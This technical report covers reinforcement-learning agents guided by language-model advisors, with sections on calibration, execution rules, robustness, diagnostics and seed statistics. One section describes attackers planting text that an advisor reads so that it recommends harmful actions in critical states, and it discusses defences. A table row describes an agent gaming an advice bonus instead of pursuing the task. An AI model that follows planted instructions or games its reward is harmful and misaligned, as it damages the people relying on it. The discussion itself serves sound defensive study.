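In the full problem, errors can build up over the steps of an episode, so the algorithm needs a more complicated adjustment and lets each state leave the exploration phase at its own time. The parameter λ controls the tradeoff between protection against bad predictions and regret when predictions are good. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 makes the regret bound for arbitrary predictions ten times larger, but cuts the exploration term in the bound for good predictions to a tenth.

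This algorithm and the execution certificate treat unfamiliar actions in opposite ways. The action with a range of 0.40 to 0.95 fails the certificate because it might be worth only 0.40, but the agent would try it in the exploration phase because it might be worth 0.95. Trying it makes sense in a simulator, where a bad episode wastes a few seconds, but rejecting it makes more sense on a robot that could break.

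Golowich and Moitra's theorem assumes a finite set of states that the agent can revisit over many episodes. It also requires a table of values, which a language model that only names an action doesn't provide. The bounds are also too loose to predict how much a real agent would lose. In the version that protects against arbitrary predictions, the episode length H appears to the tenth power under the root, because the proof was not designed to keep such factors small. With the 64-step episodes used in BabyAI, that bound would be uninformative until after more than 10¹⁸ steps.

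Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, study one long run without restarts, in which the environment can change over time. Their system's advisor is an untrusted learned policy, and its *robust baseline* is a controller with a proven limit on its worst-case cost. They measure performance as expected cost divided by the lowest possible expected cost, so 1 is perfect.

Suppose the baseline's loss is 1.5 times the minimum, while the advisor's loss equals the minimum when it is good and is 4 times the minimum when it is bad. A system that follows each for half of the run has a loss of about 1.25 times the minimum with a good advisor and 2.75 times with a bad one. Following the advisor for 90% of the run changes these to 1.05 and 3.75, so raising a fixed level of trust reduces the loss with a good advisor but increases it with a bad one. If the system could follow the advisor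 from the start, detect a bad one after a tenth of the run, and switch to the baseline, the losses would be 1 and 1.75 times the minimum.

Li and colleagues prove that if their algorithm sees only the advised actions, it faces a fixed trade-off between benefiting from good advice and limiting the harm from bad advice. If it also receives the advisor's predicted values, it can adjust its trust during the run. Its cost then approaches the minimum when the advisor is near-optimal, and otherwise stays within the baseline's limit plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. Predicted values help because the system can check them against the costs that follow, which it can't do with only an action such as "turn left".

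The theorem requires costs that change gradually with the state and the action. It also requires a baseline that recovers from disturbances, so that the total effect of one bad action stays limited. This condition can hold for a robot that drifts off its path, but not for an agent that steps into lava.

For most of the systems in this report, the hardest condition to meet is having a trusted baseline. A half-trained policy has no proven limit on its losses, so a system that falls back on it is choosing between two untrusted sources. A route planner or simple braking rule with a known worst case is a better fallback than the policy, where one exists.

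### Robots that can ask a person

A person can settle some disagreements that neither the policy nor the language model can. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy built a robot-arm system that lets a person do this, described in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Its policy learned from human demonstrations instead of reward, but the conflict is similar. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a vision-language model judges whether any of them does what the user asked.

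A second network, called a *world model*, predicts the camera images that each sequence would produce. A Gemini model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, and the system adds the option "none of the above". Another Gemini model then gives each option a probability. One of the paper's illustrations has these options for a robot that inserts a block into a hole:

| Instruction | Fails to insert | Back left hole | Back right hole | None | Robot's response |
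|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | acts |
| Dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | asks the user which side |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | asks a person to take over and correct it |

The system uses *conformal prediction* to set the probability threshold for keeping an option. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 example tasks and marked the correct options in each. A task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any stage. To cover 85% of new tasks, they take the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. If that score were 0.70, for example, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.30. In the table, this leaves one action in the first row, two in the second and only "none" in the third.

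Under this procedure, the remaining options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident, but overconfidence makes the system keep more options and ask more questions. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the 80 examples and that the written descriptions match what the actions would do. The 85% is also an average, so the rate could be lower for some kinds of instruction. When the robot learns from corrections, its proposals change, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the threshold.

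The baseline was Forewarn, an earlier system in which the language model always chooses, without calibration. The tests covered one simulated task and two real ones, each with 20 trials per type of instruction. With ambiguous instructions, the calibrated robot completed the task in 35 of 60 trials and Forewarn in 23. With clear instructions, the totals were 43 and 42, so the benefit came almost entirely from ambiguous requests. Part of that benefit must come from the user's answers, which Forewarn never receives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. The totals also exclude trials in which the robot rightly asked for help, so they can be lower than 85% without contradicting the guarantee.

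The system needed a person for 5% to 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. Another method, which brought in a person whenever several copies of the policy disagreed about the next movement, needed one for 16% to 27% of steps. Yuan and colleagues argue that disagreement over movements is a poor reason to interrupt, because there are many good ways to pick up a cup.

### The wording of the prompt

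The language model's probabilities, and therefore the outcome of a conflict, depend on how the system phrases its question. Suppose all ten proposals put the block in the right-hand hole and the user asked for the dominant-hand side. When asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list possible meanings of the request with a probability for each, judge the options under each meaning, and combine the results. If it assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, some of that 10% goes to "none of the above". This method produced the best balance between coverage and unnecessary questions. Asking the model to reason step by step often made it classify almost everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

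Tuladhar and Kinney‐Lang (2026) tested a hybrid agent in a simulated navigation task. In it, a language model advises a tabular Q-learner, which keeps a separate value for every state and action. The hybrid had a higher average success rate and reward than either part alone. Random and empty recommendations both reduced its performance, so the content of the advice mattered. They then varied the wording by giving the advisor different roles, including navigators, story characters and several versions of a caregiver, with mixed effects.

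Each agent had only ten episodes per world, which is very little for a tabular learner, so the comparison favours any agent that starts with outside knowledge. Even so, the result on wording means that changing the prompt in effect changes the advisor, so a designer who does this should repeat the calibration and choose the execution threshold again.

### Accept, veto or ask again in a simulated pharmacy

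In *PharmaSimText*, Radmehr, Singla and Käser directly compared execution rules. Their agents play a pharmacy assistant who questions a patient and then names the most likely cause of the problem. The reinforcement-learning agent receives 1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.01 for each interaction. It named the right cause 99% of the time but scored only 0.29 for asking the key questions a good assistant would ask. GPT-4 alone scored 0.84 for diagnosis and 0.67 for questions.

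In one group of hybrids, the language model suggests five questions, or two diagnoses at the end, and the reinforcement-learning agent handles them under one of three rules. Under *accept*, it must choose one of the suggestions. Under *veto*, it can choose any action if none of the suggestions ranks high enough by its own values. Under *ask again*, it requests new suggestions up to five times before choosing an action itself.

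| Advisor | Diagnosis: accept | Diagnosis: veto | Diagnosis: ask again | Questions: accept | Questions: veto | Questions: ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Letting the agent refuse advice made the biggest difference with Llama 3. When the agent was ready to give a diagnosis, Llama 3 kept suggesting more questions, so under *accept* the agent had to choose from more or less random diagnoses. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.81 instead of 0.59 for that case. With GPT-4, none of the differences between the rules was statistically significant.

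The veto was very permissive. Under the best setting for GPT-4 and Llama 3, a suggestion was acceptable if it ranked in the top 56% of the agent's actions. Five random questions would all fall outside the top 56% less than 2% of the time, while two random diagnoses would both fall outside it about 19% of the time. The veto could therefore block bad diagnoses much more often than bad questions.

This probably helped, because the agent's values are a poor guide to the quality of a question. Its reward gives no credit for asking the key questions and penalizes each one. An execution rule based on those values, including Shihab and colleagues' certificate, would tend to reject a thorough conversation because each question lowers the reward. Before a designer lets the policy overrule the advisor, the reward has to include everything the advice is supposed to improve.

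Radmehr and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that the reinforcement-learning agent made suggestions and the language model decided. When OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text, simply accepted the suggestions, the diagnosis score was perfect but the question score was only 0.30. When it could reject them and send back its own, the question score rose to 0.61 and the diagnosis score fell to 0.85. The better rule depends on whether the questions or the diagnosis matter more.

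The test may favour GPT-4 because GPT-4 wrote the first lists of key questions, which a pharmacist then corrected and extended. As an advisor, it may have scored well partly by repeating its own earlier output. The agents were also trained and tested on the same patients and diagnoses, with only the wording of the answers changed.

### Advice that someone has manipulated

An advisor that reads news, web pages or messages can receive text that someone planted to change its advice. Random corruption is a weak test of this danger. The 47% reported by Shihab and colleagues refers to wrong actions chosen without regard to the harm they would do, whereas an attacker could interfere only in the few states where one mistake would do serious harm. This would hardly change the advisor's overall accuracy. Conformal prediction does not protect against such an attack either, because manipulated inputs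 no longer resemble the calibration examples.

The certificate's limit applies whether the advice is wrong by accident or because of an attack. If the agent's value ranges are correct, it loses at most ε in value per advised step, though an attacker can choose the worst action that still passes, while random errors usually do less damage. Limiting the number of advised steps therefore limits the total loss, which is at most 0.30 for three steps at a tolerance of 0.10. This protection weakens if the attacker can also influence training, because the agent learns its value ranges partly from states that the advice led it to visit. Shihab and colleagues also point out that a hostile advisor can use up the query budget, since rejected answers still count as queries.

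Golowich and Moitra's robustness bound covers malicious predictions as well as mistaken ones, as long as the attacker can't also alter the rewards. Most real systems can't meet the bound's other conditions, so they need limits that no advice can change, such as a list of forbidden actions that the program enforces. The system can also check factual claims against the agent's observation. If the door is open according to the advice but locked on the grid, the agent can discard the whole answer.

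A designer can estimate the worst case in a simulator by replacing each reply with the lowest-valued action the execution rule would still accept and measuring the return. If the return falls much further than it does with the same number of random errors, the rule depends on the advisor being honest.

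## Finding out which part failed

A hybrid agent can fail because the advisor is wrong, the policy can't use the advice channel, following good advice doesn't increase the reward, or the advice comes at the wrong time. All four faults can produce the same low return. A designer can tell them apart by running each part alone, then changing only the advice.

### Running the parts separately

1. Train an agent without the advisor, using the same settings and number of steps.
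2. Let the advisor choose every action.
3. Run the hybrid.
4. Run the hybrid's own policy with the advisor switched off.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to such experiments, also recommends reference points such as a random agent and an oracle, which has information the tested agent lacks. A 62% success rate is good if random moves reach 5% and a route planner reaches 65%, but poor if random moves reach 55% and the planner reaches 100%.

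If the hybrid does worse than both the advisor and the agent trained without it, the fault is probably in the rule that combines them or in how the policy learns from blended actions. If the hybrid does well but its policy fails with the advisor off, the hybrid's performance depends on the advisor. An advisor that scores poorly alone can still be worth keeping, as Bonetta and colleagues' CardMaze result shows. It may give good single steps even if it can't finish a task, and a designer can grade those steps one by one, as Jain and Grossmann did with 30 hints.

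### Replacing the advice

The next tests keep the channel and swap its contents.

- *Shuffled* advice is real advice taken from another, randomly chosen state. It keeps the usual mix of recommendations and confidence scores but has no connection with the situation.
- *Constant* advice is the same in every state.
- *Inverted* advice recommends the worst action, or "short" where the advisor said "long".
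- *Perfect* advice comes from a route planner or, where none exists, from trying each action several times from a saved state in a simulator.

A designer can feed replacement advice to a trained agent with frozen weights to test whether that agent depends on the content of the original advice. Training a new agent on the replacement from the start tests whether the original content was useful. Inverted advice belongs in the first test, because an agent that receives it as an input throughout training can learn to do the opposite of what it recommends.

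| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A perfect advisor acting alone earns no more reward than the policy | The reward doesn't pay for good advice, or the policy is already close to the best possible |
| A perfect advisor earns more alone, but agents trained with its advice don't improve | The channel or the execution rule blocks the advice |
| Agents improve with perfect advice but not with real advice | The advisor is too often wrong |
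| Agents improve with perfect advice, but not when it arrives with the real system's delay | The timing is at fault |
| A trained agent does equally well with real, shuffled and inverted advice | It ignores the content, or its use of the content doesn't affect the return |
| Agents trained on shuffled advice do as well as those trained on real advice | Any gain comes from something else, such as extra exploration |
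| A trained agent does as well with constant advice as with real advice, but worse with shuffled advice | The agent gains little from the content, but changes in it still disturb the policy |

Jain and Grossmann's OpenDoor results fit the third row.

Replacing only some of the guidance can show how performance depends on the amount agents receive. *Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery* (2026) kept each retrieved piece of guidance with probability p and raised p from 0 to 1. Performance moved smoothly from that of unguided agents to that of agents guided by hand-written rules. A flat curve would have suggested that the agents weren't using the guidance, while a sudden jump would have suggested that they needed nearly all of it.

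When the advisor is at fault, comparing two advisors' answers to the same prompt can locate the error. Nourzad and Joe-Wong did this for a state in which the agent had explored for a long time and no key was visible. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini both gave plausible answers, but only one fitted the likely explanation that the agent had already picked up the key. The agent's performance dropped when it received the other answer.

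### Does the advice change the action?

The first measure of advice use compares the policy's action probabilities in one state under two pieces of advice, h and h′, with every other input o unchanged:

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | o, h) − π(a | o, h′)|

D is 0 if changing the advice leaves the action probabilities the same, and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose the advice "turn left" gives probabilities of 0.70 for left, 0.20 for forward and 0.10 for toggle, and the advice "toggle" gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Then D is 0.10. In a mixture with a fixed blending weight of 0.3, D can't exceed 0.3. When the advice enters through the reward, the comparison needs two agents trained on different advice.

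In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed a related measure for agents that send each other messages. This measure, the *causal influence of communication*, changes only the message and calculates how much information it carries about the receiver's next action. They trained pairs of agents on small games with random payoffs, where each agent could send a message before both acted. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the agents seemed to be communicating. Yet in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver. The correlation between the sender's messages and actions was just as strong when receivers got random messages throughout training. It arose because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose both.

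The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could see the payoffs, which predicted the other agent's action about as well. A language model's advice can be redundant in the same way.

The size of the weights on the advice input is weaker evidence. If they are all zero, the network ignores the advice, but large weights don't prove that the advice changes any action. Lowe and colleagues also warn that if a trained network does worse when a message is set to zero, that doesn't prove it was using the message. Networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the original input contained nothing useful. Shuffling the advice reduces this problem because the agent has received each value before, though not always in that kind of state.

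D covers only one step. When advice may affect later actions, as a plan does, the designer can start two copies of the agent from the same saved state, give each copy different advice, and compare their next 20 actions.

### Two hundred conflicts

An agent that uses its advice can still use it badly, so the second measure is how often the agent follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice. Researchers who study people advised by AI systems make the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of that work, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

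Suppose a tester records 200 conflicts. The advice is right in 90, the policy's action is right in 70, and neither is right in 40. When the hybrid doesn't follow the advice, it takes the policy's action.

| | Conflicts | Follows the advice | Keeps its own action | Hybrid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 90 | 12 | 78 | 12 |
| Policy right | 70 | 14 | 56 | 56 |
| Neither right | 40 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
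| Total | 200 | 30 | 170 | 68 |

The hybrid is right 68 times. The policy alone would be right 70 times and the advisor alone 90 times. A perfect arbiter, which picks the right side whenever there is one, would be right 160 times.

The hybrid follows 12 of 90 correct pieces of advice (13%) and 18 of 110 wrong ones (16%). These rates are too close to tell apart with so few cases, so there is no sign that the hybrid can distinguish good advice from bad. If it had followed 30 pieces chosen at random, it would have been right about 73 times.

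Of the 92 conflicts that the perfect arbiter gets right and the hybrid gets wrong, 78 are rejections of right advice and 14 are acceptances of wrong advice. Making the hybrid accept more advice would help a little. If it accepted a random share r of the advice, it would be right 70 + 20r times on average, or 90 times if it accepted all of it. To do better, it needs a score that separates right advice from wrong. A rule that accepted 60% of the right advice, but only 20% of the advice that conflicts with a right policy, would be right 54 + 56 = 110 times.

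*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that following an AI advisor more often helped people only to a limited extent. The advisor in its experiment was right in 75% of trials. Richer displays of the advice raised the share of trials in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because people followed the advisor more often, and they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting all the advice would have raised the share to 75%.

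*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) use two related rates for human decisions. The first is how often a person switches when their first choice is wrong and the advice is right, which is 12/90 = 13% here. The second is how often a person keeps a right first choice when the advice is wrong, which is 56/70 = 80% here. Neither rate covers the 40 conflicts in which both sides are wrong, so a tester should report those separately.

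The perfect arbiter sets a limit that no real system can expect to reach, because it is given the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, the best decision that someone could make from the information in both sides' predictions. A designer can approximate this benchmark by training a classifier on half of the recorded conflicts to predict which side is right, then testing the classifier on the other half.

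The rate at which the agent follows advice also needs a baseline, because a policy that draws its actions at random may take the advised action 15% of the time without any influence from the advisor. The tester should measure how often the agent takes the originally advised action in the same states when it receives shuffled advice. If that rate is also 15%, the 30 cases in which the agent followed the advice were coincidences.

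### Controls for a fair comparison

The hybrid and its competitors should make equal numbers of advisor calls. Otherwise, a difference in performance could come from the amount of advice rather than from a better query gate. Shihab and colleagues needed this control to compare their gate with an early schedule. Including a task that the policy already solves also helps, because a good gate should stop calling the advisor there. On an image-based task of this kind, their gate still made about 90 calls.

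The prompt is part of the system, so the designer has to choose it before the final test. *When Valid Signals Fail* does not meet this requirement for the first half of 2025, because Yang chose the prompt using data from January. Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates its score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, the success rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the designer tests each prompt with five seeds. The best average will then exceed the true value by about 0.07 through luck. Using new seeds for the final test removes this bias. The comparison agent should also get as many tuning attempts as the hybrid. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a DQN looked far worse than a new algorithm until the researchers tuned the DQN for the task.

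Performance under distribution shift needs a separate test that runs the policy, the advisor and the hybrid each in the new conditions. If the advisor stays accurate but the hybrid's return falls, the problem is more likely to be in the policy or the weight it gives the advice. Showing that advice helps less after a shift requires comparing two gains, which takes about twice as many seeds as measuring one gain with the same precision. If the system can make only a limited number of calls to the advisor, it also needs to save some for after the shift.

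The last test is to run the policy without the advisor, on new episodes and with learning switched off. If learning continues, the score reflects both what the policy learned from the advice and what it learned afterwards. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, for example, agents kept learning for thousands of episodes after their guidance ended. If the advice was an input to the policy, the agent should have trained on some whole episodes without it, so that the test isn't the first time the input is missing.

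### Why five seeds are often too few

A random seed determines the network's starting weights and the chance events in a run, so identical agents with different seeds can perform very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups appeared to differ significantly (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two copies of one algorithm, with five seeds each, and got p = 0.031.

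Real differences are also easy to miss. Suppose advice raises the success rate by d = 0.05, and the standard deviation between seeds is σ = 0.10. With n = 5 seeds for each agent, the standard error of the difference is

σ × √(2/n) = 0.10 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.063

A two-sided t-test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 2.31 standard errors, or 0.146, nearly three times the true gain. The experiment has roughly an 11% chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, it needs about

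n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 ≈ 63

seeds for each agent. This is why a comparison like Yang's, with five seeds and large spreads, can't show that advice had no effect.

Five seeds can be too few to detect even a large difference. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. A one-sided test would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation, because a small pilot can badly underestimate it. In their example, such an error led to a plan for 7 seeds when 17 were needed.

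The designer can reduce the number of seeds by running both agents on the same layouts and analysing the difference within each pair. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, the designer needs about 31 pairs instead of 63 seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a single shared seed may not produce real pairs. An extra input makes the network larger, so initialising it uses more random numbers, and the two agents then get different layouts. Separate seeds for the agent and the environment prevent this.

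Testing each trained agent on more episodes is no substitute for training more agents. With m test episodes for each of n seeds, the variance of the average is

σ²_seed / n + σ²_episode / (n × m)

and a larger m reduces only the second term. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) finds the same pattern in tests of language models, where adding questions helps much more than adding answers to each question. In one comparison, 1,000 questions with 256 answers each gave a 21% chance of detecting a real difference, and reaching 80% took 8,000 questions.

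Averages can also hide failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and another algorithm 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of results were consistent with a bell-shaped distribution. In one task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and those runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. At that failure rate, an experiment with five seeds has a 17% chance of including no failed runs. If only 5% of runs fail, the chance is 77%. Plotting every run shows any failures that do occur.

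Running several replacement tests on several tasks produces many comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Shihab and colleagues corrected for this across 20 comparisons of query timing. A designer with fewer resources can choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

### From symptom to repair

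*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training language models with reinforcement learning, starts with a chart that matches each symptom to a first check. The table below does the same for agents with an advisor.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the advice doesn't change the actions | The input is redundant, too small in scale or too noisy | Train with perfect advice | Rescale the input, or supply a fact the agent can't observe |
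| Perfect advice helps and real advice doesn't | The advisor is wrong in the states that matter | Grade its answers on conflicts alone | Change the prompt or the advisor, then test its confidence again |
| The agent follows right and wrong advice equally often | The confidence score doesn't separate them | Measure AUROC on conflicts | Replace the score, or stop using it to set the weight |
| The agent rejects most right advice | The execution rule relies on poor value estimates | Loosen the rule and count both kinds of error | Loosen it where mistakes are cheap, and use a trusted fallback elsewhere |
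| A trained agent keeps taking the same wrong advised action | The blending weight ignores the policy's own certainty | Set the weight to 0 in that state | Reduce the weight over time, or multiply the probabilities |
| Performance collapses without the advisor | The policy depends on the advice or never learned the task | Test without the advisor during training | Withdraw the advice gradually, and check which probabilities the update uses |
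| Total reward rises while task success falls | The agent collects the advice bonus for its own sake | Score the runs on task reward alone and look for loops | Use potential-based shaping, or let the bonus fade to 0 |
| A perfect advisor acting alone earns no more than the policy | The reward omits what the advice improves, or there is nothing left to gain | Compare both with the real goal, including costs | Correct the reward, or remove the advisor |
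| Fresh advice helps and delayed advice doesn't | Answers arrive late or stay in use too long | Vary the delay and the maximum age | Use a faster advisor, or delete answers when their facts change |
| The hybrid fails only in new conditions | The advisor, the policy or the trust between them no longer fits | Run each part alone in those conditions | Train on more varied conditions, or fall back on a safe rule |
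| Shuffled advice helps as much as real advice | The gain comes from extra exploration | Give an agent without an advisor the same amount of random exploration | Keep the exploration and drop the advisor |
| The gain disappears with new seeds | The first result was luck or a product of tuning | Run more paired seeds with a fixed prompt | Treat the gain as unproven |
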